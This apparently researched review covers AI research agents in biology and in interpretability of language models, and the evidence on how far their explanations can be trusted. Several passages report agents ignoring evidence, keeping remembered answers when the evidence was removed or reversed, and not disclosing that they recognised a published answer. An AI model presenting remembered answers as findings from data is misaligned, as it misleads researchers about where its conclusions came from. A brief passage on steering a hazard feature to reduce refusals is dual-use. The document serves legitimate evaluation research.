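The question concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage keeps its DNA in a head, called a capsid, and has a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect, often just a single species or strain.

Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands (PICIs), use phages to travel from one bacterium to another. Most PICIs take their capsids from a phage. Capsid-forming PICIs, or cf-PICIs, build their own capsids but have no tails, so they can't enter a new cell by themselves. Biologists had found identical cf-PICIs in many species of bacteria, which is hard to explain if each phage tail fits only a few species.

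He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) worked out the mechanism, which they call tail piracy. The capsids leave the cell without tails and pick up tails from phages that infect other species. The resulting hybrid can inject the cf-PICI's DNA into whichever bacteria the tail fits. Transfers like this can carry antibiotic resistance genes between species.

A laboratory can test this explanation by mixing the capsids with different tails. With tails that fit species B, the DNA should reach species B but not species C. With tails that fit species C, it should reach species C but not species B, and with no tails it should reach neither. A rival theory in which capsids get into cells without tails predicts the same result for all three mixtures.

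### What the system was given and what it proposed

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents that run on the company's language model Gemini. One agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another reviews them. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, a chess-style score that rises with each win. Another agent combines and rewrites the winners, and the cycle repeats.

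José Penadés, who co-led the laboratory work, says in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team gave the system a question they had already explored themselves. They had not published the answer because of a pending patent, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), so the system should not have been able to look it up.

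In *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Dolan (2025) reports that the researchers gave the system only information that was public before their discovery and asked it how identical cf-PICIs spread across species. Within days it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was "capsid-tail interactions", the idea that cf-PICI capsids can attach to the tails of a wide range of phages.

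Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) concluded in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that one of the AI system's five hypotheses matched the mechanism they had confirmed by experiment. They added that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

The discoverers judged the match themselves, writing with the Google researchers who built the system. Nobody knew the mechanism better, but someone who knows an answer can easily read it into a vaguer statement. As Dolan summarises it, the top hypothesis identifies the right parts and the right interaction between them, but omits an important part of the laboratory finding, which is that the capsids leave the cell before they find a tail.

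A single success is also weak evidence of how often the system is right. A system that ranked the true mechanism first on only one question in five would have had a 20% chance of passing this test.

### How much of the answer was already published

The main objection is that the system had a large hint. *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* reports that the system received a paper the team had published in 2023 about how these elements take phage tails. The remaining step was smaller. In 2023 the team believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and they later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. The system may have reached this idea because it overlooked the limitation that had held the researchers back.

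Penadés accepts much of this. He says that everything was already published "but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together. Dolan says that other leading models of the time did not produce the same hypothesis. This is some evidence that the step was not obvious, if those models had access to the same paper.

Researchers could measure how large the hint was by running the system again without the 2023 paper. They could also alter the paper to say that foreign tails never fit, and see whether the top hypothesis changes. Like the causal-parrot objection, the hint matters mainly for questions where the literature contains less of the answer.

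### Proposals nobody had tested

Researchers have also asked the co-scientist questions whose answers nobody knew. Gary Peltz of Stanford asked it how to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, by targeting the chemical changes that switch genes on and off. According to Dolan, it suggested three classes of target. Peltz's team tested drugs against each class on organoids, small clumps of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the classes reduced scarring. Those against the third failed, and one of them was too toxic to the organoids to pursue.

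Peltz also picked two targets himself, because they had more support in the literature, and neither worked. Two of the system's three targets did work, but the difference could be due to chance. If exactly two of the five targets were going to work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, had also appeared in two earlier studies of liver fibrosis.

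In the version of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* published in *Nature* in May 2026, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues report that drugs and drug combinations Co-Scientist suggested for a type of leukaemia worked on cells in the laboratory. Averaged over 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of its hypotheses also rose the longer the system ran. But a language model judges the comparisons behind these ratings, so a rising rating shows that the hypotheses are becoming more plausible to a model, not that they are true.

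Human experts gave less decisive results. They ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5.

### A drug's effect and the reason for it

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and suggests the next experiment. Its developers asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells clears away their waste by engulfing it. Robin proposed making this layer engulf more waste, and suggested drugs for human researchers to test.

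Ripasudil, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, was the best of the tested drugs. Doctors already use it for other eye conditions. *Robin* (Ghareeb et al., 2025) says that others had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, but that nobody had proposed them for the dry form on the basis of this effect.

Robin then proposed an experiment to find out how ripasudil works. The experiment measured gene activity in treated cells, and a gene called ABCA1 had become more active. This gene makes a pump that moves fats out of cells. The *Nature* abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), calls the pump a "possible novel target".

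These results support some parts of the story much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence | A further test |
|---|---|---|
| Ripasudil makes the cells engulf more | Researchers gave cells the drug and saw the increase | Repeat it in other laboratories |
| It does so by blocking ROCK | Ripasudil is known to block ROCK | Remove ROCK and see whether the drug still has an effect |
| Extra ABCA1 is one of the steps | The gene became more active in treated cells | Block ABCA1, then give the drug |
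| Engulfing more waste slows dry AMD | A biological argument | Run a clinical trial |

The experiment manipulated the drug, not ABCA1, so it shows that the drug affects ABCA1 but not that ABCA1 affects engulfing. The drug could change both without the gene contributing to engulfing.

Suppose untreated cells engulf 100 particles an hour and treated cells engulf 200. If the drug works entirely through ABCA1, treated cells with ABCA1 blocked should engulf about 100. If the change in ABCA1 is a side effect, they should still engulf about 200. A figure in between would suggest that ABCA1 is one of several routes. The experimenter would also need to block ABCA1 in untreated cells, to check whether blocking it reduces engulfing even without the drug, for example by harming the cells.

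Later checks have mostly strengthened the claim about the drug's effect. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) report further validation in cells taken directly from human tissue. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions as Robin from the same raw data. That is good evidence that Robin analysed the data correctly, but a correct analysis may not establish how the drug works.

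*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a test-ready proposal for a broader discovery. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that Robin and the co-scientist mostly presented straightforward hypotheses that a certain drug would work for a certain disease. One experiment can largely settle such a claim, whereas a mechanism needs a test for every step.

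### Reports that cite their evidence

Kosmos, a later system from some of the same researchers, makes its explanations easier to inspect. It takes a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers before writing a report. Each statement in the report links to the code that produced it or to a publication.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists rate 102 statements from the AI system's reports, and 79.4% were accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for synthesis statements, which combine findings into an interpretation. The synthesis figure appears to rest on just 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

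A reader can check a calculation by rerunning the code and a claim about the literature by opening the cited paper. These checks don't cover a conclusion that combines the two, because it appears in neither the code's output nor the paper. For example, a report might show that patients with a disease have high levels of some protein, cite a paper showing that the protein damages cells, and conclude that the protein causes the disease. Both findings could be correct, but the disease might be what raises the protein level. To notice this, a reader has to know what else could explain the findings, which they can't learn from the code or the cited paper.

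Causal explanations are usually syntheses, so the overall accuracy of 79.4% overstates their accuracy. A conclusion may also depend on several statements. If it needs three to be true, and each independently has a 79.4% chance, all three will be true only about half the time.

### Reading how agents reason

If an agent's conclusions are hard to check, people can check how it reached them instead. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, followed a set procedure. Others, such as identifying the metals dissolved in an unknown solution, required the agent to form and test hypotheses.

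They then studied a sample of 626 traces, the written records of what an agent thought, did and observed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, it drew arrows between steps that depended on each other and supported each arrow with a quotation. A program searched the resulting graphs for particular patterns.

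Suppose an agent thinks a solution contains silver. It adds chloride and a white solid forms, as it would with silver. It then adds ammonia, which should dissolve the solid if it is silver chloride, but nothing dissolves. The program counts a belief revision driven by refutation if the agent switches to lead, and ignored evidence if the agent never uses the ammonia result.

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a hypothesis after it was refuted in 26%. In 53%, the agent stated a hypothesis that it never tested. They conclude that agents can carry out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically, and that tests of final answers cannot detect this.

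The percentages are easy to misread. The 68% is the share of traces with at least one ignored result, not the share of results that agents ignored, so long traces are at a disadvantage. An agent that ignores 5% of its results will ignore at least one in 64% of traces with 20 results, but in only 23% of traces with five. This may help explain a strange result in the breakdown by model:

| Model | Ignored evidence | Revised after refutation | Left a contradiction unresolved |
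|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 21% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 13% | 8% |

Claude performed best on the tasks and tended to use its tools the most, but it also ignored evidence most often. Some of that evidence may not have mattered, since ignored evidence was more common in set procedures (82%) than in tasks that required hypotheses (60%).

The 26% figure has a different problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. How often agents leave contradictions unresolved is more informative. Claude left contradictions unresolved in 23% of traces and revised a belief after refutation in 41%, which is less bleak than the headline figures.

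The labelling also makes ignored evidence look more common than it is. Claude was told to draw an arrow only when explicit text supported it, and to leave it out if uncertain, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would seem to have ignored it. Three experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but missing arrows are harder to spot than wrong ones.

In another experiment, which does not depend on the labels, Ríos-García and colleagues started some agents partway through an earlier successful run. For the set procedures, one or two borrowed steps improved the results. For identifying molecules or dissolved metals, agents improved only when they received nearly all the steps. This suggests that getting started was not the agents' only difficulty.

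### Changing the evidence

Changing the evidence tests more directly whether an agent relies on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents three versions of each task based on biological datasets. One version changed only irrelevant details, such as the names of genes and the order of cells. Another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the third reversed that evidence.

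After irrelevant changes, agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as when they repeated the task unchanged. But when the evidence was missing, agents running on Claude still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, because they often noticed the problem and gave the original answer anyway. They often kept their answers even when the evidence was reversed. The Claude results come from only 22 tasks, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the finding does not depend on anyone interpreting a trace.

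An agent may stick to its answer because it remembers the published result. That can be reasonable for a well-established finding, since one strange dataset should not overturn decades of biology. But if the agent reports the answer as a finding from the data, it misdescribes where the answer came from.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol intended to make agents respond to evidence. Without special instructions, the paper's agent moved from hypotheses to tests and results but never explicitly updated a belief. The protocol requires the agent to give each hypothesis a probability when proposing it, and to link every later change to a specific piece of evidence. Agents following the protocol updated their beliefs both for and against their hypotheses.

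This record shows which result, according to the agent, changed its conclusion. But an agent could choose an answer first and then fill in probabilities to match. Researchers could check whether the cited result made the difference by reversing it and rerunning the agent from that point.

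## Explaining the parts of a language model with research agents

Experiments on a language model are much quicker than experiments on living cells. Anyone who has the model's files can alter an activation and see the effect almost at once, so an AI agent can run thousands of these tests. Several teams have built agents that investigate the insides of other models. The agents have plenty of data, but their explanations are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer for most parts of a language model.

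### Describing one neuron at a time

A neuron in a language model produces a number, called its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. The neuron "fires" when that number is large. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes the three steps. First, GPT-4 received text marked to show where a neuron fired and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Finally, the description was scored by how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

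The team described all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions accounted for more than half the variation in firing for only 5,203 neurons, or about 1.7%.

Even a perfect score would not show what a neuron does to the model's output. OpenAI's summary of the same title gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The neuron would fire on the same text in either case, so the score can't distinguish the two. Switching the neuron off could distinguish them, because capitals after full stops should become less likely only in the first case.

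*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a real neuron with this problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron adds the word "John" to the model's answer when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

### Patching a sentence about Mary and John

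Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP. The heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP is a block of neurons that processes each token separately. A head's attention weights show how much it draws on each earlier token. A circuit is a set of heads and MLPs that together carry out one task.

One well-studied circuit helps a model pick "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers use activation patching to find out whether a particular attention head contributes. They run the model on a second version of the sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer is "John", and save the head's output at the final "to". Then they run the model on the original sentence again, replacing the head's output at that word with the saved one.

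If the probability of "Mary" falls from 70% to 58%, that is evidence that the head was making "Mary" more likely. A rise would suggest the opposite. If the probability doesn't change, the head may have no effect, or it may have produced the same output for both sentences. For example, if the second version only replaced "store" with "park", the answer would be "Mary" both times, and patching even the most important head might change nothing.

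The choice of second sentence can also show what information a head passes on. Suppose the saved output comes from a sentence in which Peter gives a drink to Anna. If patching it into the original makes "Anna" more likely, the head passes on the name itself. If "Mary" remains the most likely prediction, the head might be passing on something more abstract, such as "the first person mentioned".

In the published account of this circuit in GPT-2 Small, some heads detect that John appears twice, and others use that information to direct attention away from John. Three "name mover" heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the end of the sentence. Two more heads make the name they attend to a less likely output, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

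### An agent with a researcher's tools

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out the role of each component in a circuit. A researcher gives the agent 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and it studies one component at a time. The agent takes the circuit as given, although different circuits can sometimes account for the same behaviour.

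In each round, the agent interprets its latest results, writes several hypotheses and chooses experiments to distinguish between them. It can inspect attention weights, patch activations, write new prompts and use the logit lens, which translates a component's output directly into probabilities for the next word. At the end, Claude groups components with similar descriptions.

In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9, one of the three name movers. It first found that the head gave over 80% of its attention to the person receiving the gift. It then tested sentences about talking instead of giving, sentences with three people, and one in which a company sends a client a proposal. The agent concluded that the head finds human recipients and makes the model more likely to output their names, and that disabling the head lowers the probability of the right name by 8 to 16 percentage points.

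The agent also concluded that the head passes on structural information and not the name, because patching did not transfer names between sentences. That is probably a mistake, since the logit lens had shown the head's output strongly favouring the recipient's name. Patching one name mover leaves two others still copying Mary, so a failed transfer is weak evidence. In the earlier example of the two arsonists, removing one match doesn't save the forest for the same reason. The agent could have addressed this problem by patching all three heads together.

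Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already explained:

| Task | Model | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give a year later than the starting year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
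| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of results, including some from patching with randomly chosen second sentences, and asked for an explanation in one go. This simpler method did about as well as the agent. Both came fairly close to the published explanations but didn't match them consistently.

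The comparison doesn't show that designing experiments is useless, because the agent started from much the same attention and logit lens results as the one-shot version, and the scoring gave it no credit for ruling out alternatives. The scoring was also coarse, since the judge, GPT-5, had to match each explanation to one of the published roles for that circuit. For the box task, 40 of the 64 listed roles are "value fetcher", so an agent that called every head a value fetcher would be right about 60% of the time on that task.

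### Published answers as a marking scheme

An agent that disagrees with a published explanation may be right. Human researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is too rare for the label to describe the head in general, but the head could still attend to the previous token in the task the label came from, which uses sentences about Mary and John.

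The value fetchers in the box task raised similar doubts. They should attend to the object in the queried box and make the model more likely to name it. Across 500 examples, some of them did not clearly do so.

A more serious problem is that Claude already knew one of the answers. When asked about the recipient circuit without running any experiments, it correctly listed all 16 heads in five of the six published groups and added two that were wrong. Readers could not have learned this from the agent's reports, because Claude did not mention recognising the task and mostly avoided the published terms. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. For the box task, Claude recalled no published findings but often guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

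To see whether Claude was relying on its memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results for the recipient task with a scrambled copy of themselves:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell sharply. The flat part need not be suspicious, because a careful reader of ten prompts could still see the pattern at α = 0.7. If a head gives 81% of its attention to the recipient, the altered data would still show about 24% on the recipient and about 57% on a random word. Only the random word changes from prompt to prompt.

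The sharp fall shows that Claude did not simply recite the published answer regardless of the data. It may still have used its memory to interpret good data. Researchers could make this harder by shuffling the numbering of the heads within each layer, which does not affect what the model computes. A remembered fact about "head 9" would then refer to the wrong head, though Claude could still remember what kinds of head to expect.

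### Swapping heads that supposedly do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model. For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. They measure how much each swap changes the model's next-word probabilities over 40 prompts, then average the two changes to get the distance between the heads.

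A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5. The score is negative if the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages for five of the circuits:

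| Task | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (GPT-2 Small) | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Recipient (Pythia) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronym | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colour | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Box | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, so the test detects something real. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published one. But the published groups for the colour task scored only 0.02. Either those groups are doubtful, or the experts saw something that the swapping test doesn't measure.

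The main weakness is that the score depends only on the grouping and not on the descriptions. An agent that correctly grouped the three name movers but said they counted commas would score as well as one that described them correctly. Two heads could also seem interchangeable because neither has much effect, and two heads with the same job might fail the test because they sit in different layers and receive different inputs. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems they found.

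### Circuits built from known programs

Another way to avoid memorisation is to use networks whose workings are known but which are not famous published examples. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench, which contains 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short programs. The job of each of the 163 components is known from these programs, so the benchmark has the ground truth that the published circuits lack.

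One of these transformers computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input c, x, a, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer flags each x, and a head in the next layer averages the flags. An agent can test this explanation by patching the MLP's output for an x into the position of the c. If it is right, the output should change to 1, 1, 2/3, the same as for the input x, x, a.

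Khan and colleagues also built an agent, HYVE, that observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three hypotheses in all. It then gives each component a description and one of five role tags, and infers what task the whole circuit performs. Two models grade the descriptions and inferred tasks, and the lower grade counts. On a sample that people also graded, the models' grades agreed well with theirs.

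| Model running HYVE | Correct tags | Description score | Correct tasks | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores look better than they are, since one tag fits 72 of the 163 components and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. Writing descriptions is a more demanding test, and the best score on it is only 0.59 out of 1.

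Khan and colleagues traced most of the failures to the testing stage. On a sample of 17 components, the hypotheses from the three stronger models nearly always followed from their observations, but their tests often covered only part of the hypothesis. For a transformer that detects spam keywords, one agent proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens, then planned an experiment that would not have tested whether it did. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, with plans averaging 1.71 out of 2 compared with 1.24 for Claude. However, nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed to run, while Claude's almost always ran.

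Removing the testing stage lowered task accuracy surprisingly little, from 83% to 69% for Gemini, from 75% to 65% for Claude, and from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. The circuits average about two components each, so a good guess from observations is often right. In a network nobody understands, however, a reader needs the test to tell whether a guess is right.

General-purpose agents may not test their explanations by intervening on the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without HYVE's fixed steps. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in 4. It identified the task as often as HYVE did when running on the same model, so a score based only on identifying the task would not have shown that Claude Code often skipped the intervention.

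The researchers also tried HYVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini, which had the best description score on the constructed circuits, described only 1 correctly. It often mistook correlation for causation, calling a component a cause because its output pointed towards the answer, although patching showed that Llama barely depended on it. Ten components are too few to rank the three models that wrote the descriptions.

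### Finding features and naming them

In these tests, the agent knew which components to study. But someone who wants to know how a model handles requests about explosives, for example, must first find the relevant parts. Many researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a long list. These items, called features, often seem to match single concepts better than neurons do.

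*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that finds and explains features. To find features for Spanish, for example, it compares activations on Spanish prompts with activations on other prompts. To explain a feature, it writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not, then uses the results to revise the feature's label. One label was initially about "knowledge and understanding" in technology, but the revised version described informal French in discussions of technical problems.

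The system ranks labels on seven measures, and the top label was a revised one for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These figures don't clearly show that revision helps, because the original label was compared with as many as four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. The results for Claude and Gemini are therefore close to chance, and GPT-4o mini's typical revision may have been worse than its original. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final label, on new prompts.

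Another weakness of the seven measures, shared with OpenAI's 2023 scores, is that they assess when a feature is active but not what it does. InterpAgent can intervene on a feature, but it does not normally use the result to rank labels. In one demonstration, it found a feature related to hazardous content, and pushing the activation in the opposite direction made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request. The model still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. This causal evidence is useful but comes from only a few prompts.

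### Whether neurons were legible all along

Researchers turned to features, and to methods that translate whole activations into text, partly because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to explain. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neuron.

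Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for OpenAI's 2023 project, now thinks this picture is mostly wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued that researchers can study most neurons directly. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now attributes the response to cats and cars to a V shape that both contain. Other neurons seem to start responding to related things during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

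Neurons in recent models can take strongly positive or strongly negative values, and Cammarata counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these ends have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

This 90% and the 1.7% from 2023, which the essay sets side by side, measure different things. To count toward the 1.7%, a neuron needed a short description that predicted most of the variation in its firing. The 90% depends on a judgement about whether a neuron's activations, mainly the strong ones, belong together. Someone who accepts "do it yourself" as an offshoot of "iy" will find more neurons with one job than someone who doesn't. Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on such choices and calls the essay a working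 hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence. Agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. A model judge given only a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The test was fairly easy because it compared passages with random text. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would do well. Passages about Utah would make a harder comparison.

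In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The test improves on the 2023 scores by giving most weight to the firings that affect the model most. But it still doesn't check whether a description of the neuron's effect is correct, since a description of when the full-stop neuron fires could restore its activations without mentioning capital letters.

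*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) suggests caution about any high success rate. It recalls a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. Interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Researchers should therefore also test an agent that labels neurons on a random network, where good descriptions ought to be rare.

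Work beyond Goodfire's also supports the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The John neuron fires on both password tools and Gospels, but it doesn't count as adding two unrelated concepts because it adds the same name each time.

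A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested the use of neurons for safety work. Neurons chosen partly by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. These experiments used models whose files are public. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same techniques would work on those companies' private designs, a point that *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes about Goodfire's results.

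## When many explanations of one network pass the same test

Comparing an agent's explanation of a circuit with a published one assumes that only one explanation is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations. Nearly every network had several explanations that passed the standard tests, and some had hundreds of thousands.

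The first network Méloux and colleagues studied computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. They tried two ways of explaining such a network. One was to look for a circuit inside it that computes XOR and then work out what the circuit's neurons compute. The other was to start with an algorithm they suspected the network used and look for the neurons that carry it out.

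### Starting from the circuit

In the circuit-first search, a program removes neurons and connections in every possible combination and keeps the circuits that still compute XOR perfectly. In one tiny network, 85 circuits passed. The program then tries to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation is valid if some cut-off separates the activations that should count as "on" from those that should count as "off". The 85 circuits averaged about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

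The paper's appendix lists 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another XOR network. In half of them, a first-layer neuron, here called P, is on unless both inputs are 1, and another, Q, is on only when both inputs are 0. A neuron in the next layer, R, receives both signals. R might be computing "P or Q", or it might just be copying P:

| Inputs | P | Q | If R is "P or Q" | If R is "P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
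| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (never happens) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two formulas disagree only when P is off and Q is on. No input produces that combination, so both describe R equally well.

The choice of cut-off creates a further ambiguity. R's activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when exactly one is 1. R copies P if the top two levels count as "on", but already computes XOR if only the highest level does. In some of the 24 interpretations, R computes XOR and the output neuron copies it. In others, the output neuron does not use R and reverses the signal from a different neuron.

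Someone could investigate that disagreement by changing R alone and seeing whether the output changes. The circuit-first search doesn't do this, because it checks interpretations only against the activations that normal inputs produce. Interventions might therefore eliminate many of the 45,543 explanations. The total also grows quickly because the numbers of possible readings for each neuron multiply. A single circuit with five neurons and three possible readings of each would have up to 243 interpretations.

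### Starting from an algorithm

The algorithm-first search does use interventions. It relies on a theory called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this theory to define when a network implements an algorithm. Roughly, we must be able to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that changing a part has the same effect as changing its variable.

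Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The player sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether the pairs are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. For two circles and two stars, the answer is yes. It is also yes for a circle and a square followed by a star and a moon, because neither pair matches. For two circles followed by a star and a moon, it is no. A network might solve the puzzle with this algorithm:

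- first = whether the first two pictures match
- second = whether the last two pictures match
- answer = yes if "first" and "second" agree, no otherwise

To test this, a researcher uses an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. Suppose the network sees two circles, a star and a moon, and answers no. The researcher then runs it on an input whose first pair doesn't match, and copies only the activations that supposedly store "first" into the original run. Under the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to yes. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

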